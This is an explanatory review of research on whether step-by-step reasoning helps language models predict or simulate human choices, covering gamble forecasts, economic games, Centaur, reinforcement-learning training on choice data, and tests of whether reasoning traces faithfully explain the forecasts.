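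In an experiment on forecasting demand, reasoning made the match with people worse. A forecaster's reaction to errors can be written as

next forecast = last forecast + α × (actual demand − last forecast).

In a stable market, the best α is 0 because the errors are only noise. People overreacted, with an α of 0.59. Llama 70B's α was 0.36 with the original prompt, which was already closer to the optimum. If reasoning pushed it even closer, that would explain the worse match with people.

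### Removing steps and repeating decisions

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Zhang and colleagues had the model reason in set stages, such as analysing demand and then comparing costs with benefits. They replaced one stage at a time with a statement that its information was unknown, and had the model decide again.

In the experiments where reasoning had helped, many of the stages had no clear benefit individually and some made the match worse, while in the experiments where it had not helped, some individual stages improved the match. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps when the stages work well together. That is plausible, but telling a model that demand is unknown adds a new fact as well as removing a step, and a sensible manager who did not know the demand might order a different amount. The results show that the decision changes with what the trace contains,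 but they indicate only roughly what each stage contributed.

The researchers also had another language model read the traces and score each one for "freezing", which means arguing for repeating the same decision out of uncertainty or caution. In many of the experiments, simulated participants whose traces showed more freezing made decisions less like people's, mainly because their decisions varied too little. Real participants chase recent demand and react to bad results, even when they would do better to keep their orders the same.

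This correlation is partly built in. When a trace gives reasons for ordering the same number again, the order usually stays the same, so a participant with many such traces is bound to vary little in what they order. Freezing is therefore more a description of the lack of variety than an explanation for it.

Models also chose more consistently than people in the Iowa Gambling Task, where players draw repeatedly from four decks and learn from their gains and losses which decks are worth choosing. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, compared 1,763 Chinese students with three models, which were tested with and without step-by-step prompts. The students were better than the models at combining results over time. The researchers excluded some model runs because they kept repeating choices without adapting. These are differences between models and people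 in general, so they don't show how step-by-step reasoning affected the models' choices.

### Games with other players

Reasoning also worsened the match in one of the operations experiments that required players to learn from each other. Four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and some of them may know whether it is good. A long wait for delivery suggests that informed customers have bought it, while a short wait suggests that they have not, just as an empty restaurant makes diners wary.

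None of the eleven models reproduced both effects, even before the researchers added the reasoning prompt. When informed customers might be present, DeepSeek-V3's rate of buying at a three-week wait rose from 0.7% to 89.1%, so it treated the queue as a good sign. But it bought nearly every time at the shortest wait in both cases. The possible presence of informed customers lowered GPT-4's rate at the shortest wait from 100% to 11.7%, but GPT-4 treated longer waits only as a drawback.

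In simpler games, better reasoning can make a model behave less like people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of comparisons between models and people in games, includes a 2024 study of this game by Kitadai and colleagues. In that study, models with stronger reasoning played closer to the theoretical solution and less like people.

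Other studies in the review found that models were more generous or cooperative than people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single round, compared with 37% for people. These studies tested whether models could simulate or resemble people, not whether they could predict people's choices.

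Predicting another player's choices also requires working out what that person knows and wants. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask about people's beliefs and intentions. Models failed more often when they reasoned longer, and limiting the length of their reasoning reduced the failures. This suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of the failures, and that the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Models did best with a moderate amount of reasoning. Because these questions have correct answers, the results may not apply to predicting what people will do.

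### Gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion

Reasoning made models more like people in one experiment, reported by Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*. The experiment used a game with four buttons to separate gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. When pressed, one button shows red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the other three show each color half the time. A player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which button is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the models played more than 55,000 in total.

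Bayes' rule gives the best conclusion from any set of results. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. After two reds and a green, the multiplier is 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2, or about 0.65, so that button is now less likely to be the biased one than a button the player has never pressed.

The researchers calculated how often each player would have won by pressing the same buttons but using Bayes' rule for the final answer. The difference between this rate and the player's real success rate shows how much the player lost through poor inference. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a near-optimal player. The difference between its success rate and the Bayes' rule rate shows how much the original player lost by pressing uninformative buttons.

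With more reasoning, models lost much less through poor inference, and some of the best reasoning models matched or beat people. Models got only slightly better at choosing which buttons to press. People found the biased button about 61% of the time, about the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best quarter of human players did about seven percentage points better and were clearly better than every model at choosing what to press.

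Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a formula for how players remember evidence:

new memory = (1 − β) × old memory + latest evidence.

A player with a β of 0 keeps all the evidence. A player with a positive β forgets earlier results, and one with a negative β gives them too much weight. More reasoning moved β closer to 0 in most of the reasoning models and made their final answers follow the evidence more strictly. Both changes made them more like skilled human players.

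The same explanation could cover both this result and the seemingly conflicting gamble results, where reasoning overshot people's choices. Skilled players of the button game come fairly close to the correct inference, so a model that becomes more accurate also becomes more like them.

The models played the game for themselves, so the experiment measured resemblance, not prediction.

### A pull towards the normative answer

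*SimBench* found that reasoning did not raise scores, and suggests that this is because reasoning makes models deliberate too rationally, while people often rely on rules of thumb. Under this hypothesis, which the researchers did not test, reasoning pulls a model towards the normative answer, meaning the one that some standard of good decision-making recommends.

The best evidence comes from gambles, where Liu and colleagues could compare each forecast with expected value. The widget orders are consistent with it, since both averages moved towards the most profitable order.

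The hypothesis is harder to apply to surveys. There is no normative answer to which political party a person prefers, so it's unclear what an overly rational model would get wrong.

Games have the opposite problem, because more than one standard applies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player serves their self-interest by betraying but wins social approval by cooperating. If betraying too often and cooperating too often both count as "too normative", almost no result could contradict the hypothesis. In a proper test, researchers would choose the standard in advance and then check whether reasoning moves a model's answers towards it even when people do the opposite.

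### Post-training and lost variety

Another proposed cause is the post-training of chat models. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers then teach it to follow instructions and give responses that people rate highly. This could reduce variety because it rewards whichever response scores best.

One common method has an ideal result that can be written as a formula:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ λ),

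where a smaller λ lets training change the model more. Suppose a base model accepts an offer 60% of the time and rejects it 40% of the time, and that accepting earns one more point of reward. If λ is 0.5, the odds of accepting rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11. The model now accepts 92% of the time, although the raters may have had only a mild preference.

*SimBench* tested this idea on 13 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people's answers became more evenly split, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. With two options, that is a split of about 76/24. When people were more divided than that, tuning tended to make the forecasts worse.

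The researchers also estimated that lost variety contributed −1.74 points to the effect of tuning, while everything else that tuning changed, which they think was mostly better instruction-following, contributed +6.46 points. On these figures, tuning helped overall. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from how the researchers obtained the forecasts, because they used the probabilities of the answer tokens for base models but asked tuned models to state percentages.

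Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, avoided this problem by using token probabilities for both kinds of model. They had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, including bargaining, price negotiation and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each pair, they checked which model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions. They excluded pairs that didn't give usable predictions.

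The base model won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons. The result held when both models received identical prompts and when the prompt directly asked the models to predict what a human would do. But post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games with only one round, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 in later rounds.

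Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave. In their view, this helps the model predict simple decisions, where people often do roughly what theory recommends, but not the bluffing and retaliation that develop over several rounds. To support this, they compared predictions for one-round games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, and an average correlation of 0.41 with post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 with base models' predictions.

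That evidence covers only one-round games, and a simpler explanation is possible for later rounds. The prompt then includes the player's earlier decisions, and base models may just be better at continuing a pattern because they are trained only to continue text. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

Post-training thus made predictions worse in tests, at least for long games and for questions that divide people. It may also explain the effects of reasoning, but that is still a conjecture. Shapira and colleagues took each prediction before the model had written anything, so their experiment involved no reasoning traces. To test the conjecture, researchers would need to compare base and post-trained models, each with and without reasoning.

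The formula describes how often a model gives each response. When a researcher asks the model to forecast percentages, "60%" is itself a response, and training could reward it as easily as any other. The formula is therefore better at explaining why a model playing a participant would keep making the same choice than why its forecast percentages would be wrong.

### Tasks where thinking also makes people worse

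Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead authors as the gamble study, tested whether the same tasks would reveal where reasoning hurts models. The researchers predicted that reasoning would hurt a model only if the model shared the limitation that causes the problem in people, such as difficulty describing a face in words.

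Researchers chose six tasks and expected reasoning to reduce accuracy in three. In the first of these, the model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to judge whether a new string follows them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. Most other models also did worse, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. In the second, the model has to recognise a face among similar ones, and all six models tested did worse with reasoning.

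In the third task, which involves repeated decisions, the model sorts ten vehicles into two categories. It is told after each guess whether it was right, and it repeats the list until it makes no mistakes. One feature predicts the right category 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has its own colour, so a player can memorise the category for each colour. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. With reasoning, it tended to get stuck at about eight out of ten, the score a player would get by relying only on the 80% feature.

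In the other three tasks, either people have a limitation that models lack, or the models did too badly without reasoning for reasoning to make them much worse. One task is to choose the best of four apartments after reading a long list of facts about each. People struggle to remember the facts, but a model can look back at all of them, and reasoning generally helped the models that gave an answer. The 2024 version of the paper reported no negative effects in these three tasks. The abstract of the version published in 2025 is more cautious, reporting both positive and negative effects.

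These experiments show that reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy on certain tasks, at least for models from 2024. They apply to predicting people only by analogy, because all six tasks have correct answers and the researchers scored accuracy, not agreement with people. The vehicle task suggests one way reasoning might hurt such predictions. If a reasoning trace leads a model to apply a general rule, such as "people choose the better deal", the model may neglect the many cases in which they don't.

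An experiment could test the broader idea that reasoning hurts forecasts because people often choose without much thought, but none of these studies ran one. Researchers could ask some participants to answer quickly and others to deliberate first, then check which group the model's reasoned forecasts match better. If the idea is right, reasoning should improve forecasts for the people who deliberated and worsen them for those who answered quickly.

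## Can a model be trained to reason its way to better predictions?

A model that is only prompted to reason relies on its existing tendencies, which pulled its forecasts towards expected value in Liu and colleagues' study of gambles. Training can change those tendencies. Zhu and colleagues rewarded a model for writing reasoning that ended in accurate forecasts of people's choices, and its error fell by almost four-fifths. But they detected no difference in error between this model and the same model trained to forecast without reasoning.

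### Rewarding accurate forecasts

They started with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. To save computing, they left these alone and trained about 81 million extra ones. They split choices13k into 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing. (The total exceeds the usual count of about 13,000, apparently because some problems appear more than once. All copies of a problem went into the same set.)

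For each training problem, the model wrote 12 attempts, each with some reasoning followed by the percentage of people it expected to choose each option. Each attempt earned

reward = 1 − |predicted share − observed share|,

where both shares are for option B. If the two percentages didn't add up to 100, this reward was zero. An attempt could earn another 0.5 for its format, half for stating exactly one forecast in the required form and half for putting it after the reasoning. The model learned the format within a few steps, so from then on the accuracy of the forecast made nearly all the difference, whatever the reasoning said.

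The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose 71% of people chose option B and, to keep the example small, the model made only three attempts, forecasting 60%, 76% and 41%. Their rewards are 0.89, 0.95 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.847. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the attempts' "advantages", which are +0.043, +0.103 and −0.147. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the 60% and 76% attempts, especially the 76% one, and less likely to produce the text of the 41% attempt.

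Comparing attempts within a group accounts for the problem's difficulty. A reward of 0.85 is poor if the other attempts received 0.95, but good if they received 0.6.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the 76% attempt contained an irrelevant remark, training would make that remark more likely too. But over thousands of problems, only steps that tend to accompany good forecasts should become consistently more likely. GRPO also limits how much any one update can change a token's probability, and applies a small penalty if the model drifts far from its original behaviour.

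The original version of GRPO failed on this task. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small differences in reward can count as much as large ones. If the three rewards in the example had differed by only a tenth as much, the divided advantages would have been the same. The model trained with the original version ended up calculating expected values the same way for every problem and then always forecasting 50%, the most common share in the data. Changing the reward formula or adding a bonus for varied forecasts did not help, but removing the division did.

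### Accuracy with and without reasoning

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce the recorded percentages directly. Standard fine-tuning trained the model on the whole text, while "Centaur-style" fine-tuning trained it only on the tokens that recorded human choices.

| Forecaster | MSE | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training, with reasoning | 0.0694 | 26.3 |
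| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 0.0148 | 12.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning, no reasoning | 0.0144 | 12.0 |
| Centaur-style fine-tuning, no reasoning | 0.0155 | 12.4 |
| Best earlier neural model | 0.0113 | 10.6 |

Before training, the model did worse than always predicting 50%, which would give an MSE of roughly 0.05. All three kinds of training improved it greatly, but none made it as accurate as Peterson and colleagues' best neural model, which takes payoffs and probabilities as numerical inputs instead of a text description. That model's score comes from the earlier paper, so the test problems were probably different and the gap is approximate.

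The difference between reinforcement learning and standard fine-tuning was 0.0004 (p = 0.56). If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large 56% of the time. The result gives no reason to prefer either method, but it doesn't prove that they are equally good.

The published standard errors show how much remains uncertain. Each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.0006. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0006² + 0.0006²), or about 0.00085, and a 95% confidence interval is

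0.0004 ± 1.96 × 0.00085,

which runs from about −0.0013 to +0.0021. The reasoning model's MSE could therefore be about 9% lower than the other model's or 14% higher. To show that the methods are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter, then show that the plausible differences all fall within that margin.

Judging by the reported statistics, the researchers seem to have treated the two sets of errors as separate samples, although both models forecast the same 1,462 problems. Comparing the errors problem by problem would have been a more sensitive test, because it removes the variation from some problems being harder for both models. The standard errors also don't include variation between training runs.

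The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training method changed too. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce text, so when the right answer is 71%, its objective doesn't score 70% as a better forecast than 30%, whereas the reinforcement learning reward does. Reasoning may have helped while some other part of reinforcement learning hurt, or the other way round. The comparison lacks a model trained by reinforcement learning, with the same reward, to answer directly. The untrained model forecast better when it was given the trained model's reasoning, so the traces did contain something useful, but that doesn't show that writing a trace is better than learning to forecast without one.

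### A smaller model and a larger bill

Reinforcement learning worked much less well on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Its MSE was 0.0526, about what it would have scored by always answering 50%. Standard fine-tuning brought the same model's MSE down to 0.0162, close to the result for the larger Qwen.

Gemma's traces rarely calculated or compared expected values, which Zhu and colleagues think probably contributed to the failure. Reinforcement learning can only reward reasoning that a model sometimes produces, so it can't reinforce correct expected-value calculations if none of the model's attempts contains one. Fine-tuning avoids this problem by showing the model the right answer. The result fits the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, but Gemma and Qwen differ in more than size, so comparing just these two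 is weak evidence for it.

Reinforcement learning also took about 64 times as many chip-hours as each kind of fine-tuning, and on faster chips. Training Qwen with reinforcement learning took 80 hours on four H100s, while each kind of fine-tuning took about 5 hours on a single, older A100. Producing forecasts for the whole dataset at every saved stage of training took about 30 hours with reasoning and 5 without, because the reasoning model typically wrote 500 to 650 tokens per problem and the others wrote at most 30.

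Someone who only wants to predict people's choices about gambles therefore has little reason to use a model that reasons step by step. Such a model also gives reasons for its predictions, which are valuable to a psychologist if they are right.

### Centaur: forecasts without reasons

Centaur-style fine-tuning is named after Centaur, a model that covers far more than gambles. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They turned each participant's session into English text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participant's responses. Centaur gives a probability for each possible response without writing out any reasoning.

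Each model's score is its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the response the participant actually made. Lower is better, and giving two options equal probability scores 0.69. On participants left out of the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. A model that gave the actual response a probability of 64% every time would score 0.44, and one that gave it 57% would score 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

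Critics have questioned why Centaur is this accurate. Before each forecast, it sees the participant's earlier choices, which often follow patterns such as repeating or alternating. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform specialised models even when the text did not describe any task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

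Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the researchers deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". When they removed everything except the participants' choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two. But its predictions got worse with every change, so it was using some of the removed information.

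Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The "J" test is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the text showed participants not following the test's instruction, and a good forecaster would base its predictions on what they had done.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information more selectively. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, but kept the participants' choices. By the researchers' measure, this eliminated 75.7% of what the models had learned. It also made the models' forecasts worse than chance, so these models, at least, were not relying on choice history alone.

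They also found that models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer could match a reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned.

Centaur also has trouble simulating participants, which is a different task from predicting their choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping after 50 rounds. If a player sticks with the better option and switches a few rounds after the swap, the rule "they will do what they did last time" predicts nearly every choice correctly. But a player simulated with that rule would never switch.

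Centaur showed a similar weakness. It predicted the next choice better than the original Llama did. But when it played from its own earlier choices, it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. A standard learning formula, rather than people, generated the choices it had to predict, so this test alone does not show how Centaur compares with human players.

The evidence from a second game is mixed. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. The two teams used different measures, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

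*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's choices does not show that Centaur shares their mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism and could probably be fitted to any data with regular patterns. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic human limitations, so it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions.

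Binz and colleagues also propose using Centaur to find explanations, and these objections matter less for that use. In their example, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices, and it generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. When written as a formula, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur.

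They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. In these cases, people chose a product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A revised formula that combined the two considerations fitted about as well as Centaur. A model first suggested the explanation in writing, but the evidence for it came from turning it into a formula and testing it against people's choices.

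### Teaching a model how to reason about one user

Training models to reason has shown clearer gains in predicting what individual app users will do next. *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Its models took a user's history and predicted actions such as liking a video or clicking an advertisement, how long the user would watch, and what they would write to customer service.

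Turning on Qwen3's built-in thinking mode made little consistent difference across four model sizes. The largest, the 8-billion-parameter model, scored 30.82 on average without thinking and 30.77 with it. The 4-billion and 1.7-billion models gained 0.8 and 1.2 points, and the smallest lost 0.25. Chen and colleagues report that the thinking traces mostly contained generic justifications and shallow guesses.

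They therefore designed a fixed plan for the reasoning. The model describes the user's stable characteristics, then their recent interests and mood, then how well the current item suits them. Next, it judges whether the decision is deliberate or mostly random, and states its prediction. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote several traces for each example, and the researchers kept only those whose predictions matched what the user did. They fine-tuned the smaller models on 9,881 of these examples, all from users who were not in the test.

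| How Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training, thinking off | 30.82 |
| Correct answers only | 31.62 |
| Free-form reasoning and answers | 34.34 |
| Planned reasoning, without filtering out wrong predictions | 37.44 |
| Planned reasoning, with filtering | 41.40 |

Training on answers alone barely helped, unlike in the gamble study. One likely reason is that the traces came from a model 15 times larger and could contain some of its knowledge of how people behave, which the answers could not. Researchers could separate this effect from the benefit of reasoning by training the small model on traces it wrote itself.

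The particular plan may also matter less than it seems from the table. An earlier method, training on model-written explanations of users' actions, scored 37.85, slightly higher than the planned reasoning without filtering.

Much of the improvement was on yes-or-no actions, where the untrained models expected too much activity. The score for these is F1, which penalises both missed actions and false alarms:

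F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of predicted actions that happened, and recall is the share of real actions that the model predicted. If a user likes 10 of 100 videos and a model predicts 50 likes, including all 10 real ones, its precision is 0.2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.33. The study multiplies F1 by 100. With the full training, Qwen3-8B's F1 on advertisements rose from 22.96 to 40.97, and it made fewer false positive predictions.

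Chen and colleagues also removed one part of the plan at a time and retrained the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Leaving out the user's recent interests and mood lowered its score on yes-or-no actions from 28.80 to 19.65. This was worse than the 21.78 it scored with free-form reasoning, so either the parts don't contribute independently or the results vary a lot between training runs.

Leaving out the final statement of the prediction lowered the score to 23.96, a larger drop than leaving out the user's stable characteristics caused. That statement adds no information about the user, so some of the benefit must come from making the trace lead clearly to an answer, or from chance, rather than from a better understanding of people.

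The teacher model was sometimes given the answer or a hint about it. For watching time, it received a rough range based on the true figure, and for customer-service messages, it saw the actual message, so those traces may be explanations made up after the fact. It had no such help with yes-or-no actions, but a badly reasoned trace could still pass the filter if the model guessed correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the traces are not direct evidence of how users think.

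### What other training methods reward

Some researchers reward predictions of individual actions the way Zhu and colleagues rewarded forecasts for a group. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on real online shopping sessions to write a reason and then predict the shopper's next action. With fine-tuning alone, the model predicted 16.76% of actions exactly, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 27.72%. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to write reasons, so the gain reflects the value of reinforcement learning, not of reasoning.

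A model could earn easy rewards by always predicting that the shopper will leave the site, because that prediction needs no further detail, such as the words of a search. This shortcut is similar to the constant 50% forecasts in the gamble study. To discourage it, the researchers gave much larger rewards for getting the details of harder actions right.

They had no record of the shoppers' true reasons, so they rewarded the model's confidence in the reasons it wrote, measured by how far its probabilities for each token were from evenly spread over the vocabulary. But a model can be confident about a motive the shopper never had. *Customer-R1* (2025) also has the model write a reason first, but rewards the prediction only when every required detail of the action is correct.

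*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) describes a reward for forecasting the range of ways people might respond to something. The model gives several possible responses with probabilities, and part of the reward depends on how well they cover the real ones. Another part is a variety score that discourages near-duplicates. For example, if one of the six pairs among four predicted responses is too similar, the score falls from 1 to 5/6. The variety score directly targets the lack of variety in many models' simulations of people.

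In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted simulated customers that would bargain and resist pressure when talking to automated sales or service agents. They rewarded conversations that followed formatting rules and met written criteria, such as staying in character, reasoning in depth and spotting manipulation. Unlike in the methods above, these rewards don't depend on matching what a real person did.

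The researchers added the parts of their method to Qwen3-8B one by one. Its overall score for whole conversations rose from 58.80 to 59.65 with thinking switched on, then to 60.22 with instructions to reason about the customer's goals, 63.00 with fine-tuning on example conversations, and 65.79 with reinforcement learning. Thinking alone had a much larger effect on one measure in a harder test with manipulative agents, where it lowered the score for robotic tone from 86.4 to 31.4.

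GPT-4o judged these conversations and had also helped write the customer profiles. Three human evaluators compared the larger, 32-billion-parameter version with and without reinforcement learning. They preferred the version with it in 55 conversations and the version without it in 33, with 32 ties. The scores show that the simulated customers became more convincing and harder to manipulate, but the tests did not compare the conversations with what real customers said, so they can't show that real customers would have said the same things.

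## Does the trained model's reasoning explain why people chose?

Zhu and colleagues trained models to forecast choices about equally well with or without reasoning, so the main argument for the reasoning is that it might explain the choices. They describe the reasoning traces as verbal theories of how people decide. Their experiments give fairly good evidence that the traces influence the model's forecasts, but much weaker evidence that the traces describe people's reasons. When they trained the model on artificial choices with a known cause, its traces often included reasons that had played no part in those choices.

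### The reasons in the traces

The trained model usually writes an itemised list. It calculates and compares expected values, considers how people feel about risk and which biases might affect them, and then arrives at a forecast. Zhu and colleagues split the traces into separate items and had another model, GPT-4.1, name the psychological effects in each one. These are the six most common labels and one rare one:

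| Reason | Meaning | Times cited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | People compare the options' average payoffs | 6,495 |
| Risk aversion | People prefer the less uncertain option | 5,210 |
| Loss aversion | Losses matter more to people than equal gains | 1,676 |
| Certainty effect | People give extra weight to a sure outcome | 1,453 |
| Risk seeking | People prefer the more uncertain option | 710 |
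| Probability weighting | People treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are | 470 |
| Complexity aversion | People avoid complicated options | 11 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that expected value and risk aversion are the main explanations for these choices, and suggest that theorists pay more attention to rational accounts of behaviour. The counts are weak support for this. They show how often the model mentions a reason, which may have little to do with how much the reason affects the forecast, let alone how much it affected people. Before training, the model already calculated expected values and discussed attitudes to risk, so some of the mentions carry over from then.

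GPT-4.1 was instructed to use terms "from established psychological concepts" in its labels, so it would probably have given any new idea in a trace a familiar name or left it out.

Some of the cited reasons also fit the experiment poorly. GPT-4.1 found the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words, 278 times, but Zhu and colleagues described every gamble in the same format. Loss aversion is doubtful too, because participants could not lose their own money. If they treated losses as zero, risky options would have become more attractive, whereas loss aversion makes them less attractive. Participants may have disliked losses anyway, but to find out, researchers would have to vary whether people can really lose money.

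A reason can be correct but too vague to be much of a theory. Risk aversion is compatible with 55% of people taking a sure sum or with 85% taking it. A psychologist who reads "people dislike risk" and then "70%" has no rule for getting from the reason to the number, so can't work out what the theory predicts for a new gamble.

### What the human raters judged

Zhu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers from universities to compare traces written by the model before and after training. Half worked in psychology or cognitive science, and most of the others in computer science. Each volunteer saw ten gambles with both traces side by side, in random order and without the final forecasts, and chose the trace that seemed more reasonable.

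They preferred the trained model's trace in 123 of 200 trials (61.5%). The standard error was 5.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 72%. The preference is probably real, but it could be very small.

This tests plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing with faithfulness. The raters had no information about why the participants had chosen as they did, so they could only judge whether the reasons sounded sensible. Someone who had learned about loss aversion in a psychology course might well prefer a trace that mentioned it, whether or not loss aversion had affected anyone's choice.

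Zhu and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to act as an expert and score the trained model's answers from 0 to 100. The scores rose slightly at first, levelled off after about one pass through the training data and dipped towards the end. The forecasts were most accurate after about 2.6 passes. At least by this measure, better forecasts did not come with better explanations.

### Swapping traces between models

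Zhu and colleagues tested whether the traces affected the forecasts by swapping traces between the trained and untrained models. They had both models answer the same test problems, cut the final forecast from each answer, and gave the remaining text to the other model to finish. The table shows the mean squared error (MSE) of the resulting forecasts.

| Model making the forecast | With its own trace | With the other model's trace |
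|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| Trained | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

Giving the untrained model the trained model's traces closed 88% of the gap between the two. In the reverse swap, the trained model was given a poor trace and forecast as badly as if it had never been trained, although it could presumably still see the gamble and might have corrected the mistake. Its forecast clearly depended on the trace it was given.

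It is less clear which part of the text mattered. Zhu and colleagues removed only the final forecast in its required format. They say the reasoning often includes a step where the model weighs the factors and makes a prediction. If that step contains a phrase such as "about 70% will choose B", the other model only has to copy the number. Even a vaguer phrase such as "most people will find B more attractive" reveals which option most people are predicted to choose.

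The traces must have conveyed something about which gambles were popular, and by how much, because they reduced the untrained model's MSE from 0.0694 to 0.0212. A trace that conveyed only "people will be fairly evenly split" could have reduced it to about 0.05, which is the MSE from always forecasting 50% on these gambles. The traces could have conveyed the extra information by giving good reasons or by stating a forecast in words.

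Researchers could separate these possibilities by editing the traces. They could delete every sentence that states or hints at a forecast and keep only the reasons. Or they could keep the verbal forecast and change the reasons, for example by attributing a preference for the sure sum to its simplicity instead of its safety. If the final number stayed the same after this second edit, the particular reasons would have had little effect on it.

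Zhu and colleagues also asked their two fine-tuned models to write reasoning, although they had trained both to forecast without it. When they gave these traces to the untrained model, its MSE was 0.0785 with traces from standard fine-tuning and 0.0728 with traces from Centaur-style fine-tuning. Both are slightly worse than its MSE of 0.0694 with its own traces.

This negative result is important because the fine-tuned models forecast well when they answered directly. They had learned a lot about which gambles people choose, but the reasons they wrote on request conveyed none of that knowledge. Anyone who asks an accurate model to explain its predictions might get the same kind of text. Reinforcement learning did produce traces that helped, probably because the model wrote a trace before each forecast during training, and traces that led to accurate forecasts became more likely.

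### Artificial choices with a known cause

Nobody knows exactly why thousands of people chose as they did, so it is hard to tell whether a trace gives the right reasons. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the human percentages with artificial ones and repeated the training. They had written the rule that produced the artificial choices, so they knew the right explanation.

In one of these experiments, the percentages depended only on how many possible outcomes each gamble had:

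share choosing A = outcomes in B ÷ (outcomes in A + outcomes in B).

If A has one possible outcome and B has two, two-thirds of the imaginary people choose A, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. The model learned to predict these choices very well. Its accuracy reward rose towards 0.97 out of 1, so its forecasts were off by about three percentage points on average. Always answering 50% would have scored only 0.83 in this example.

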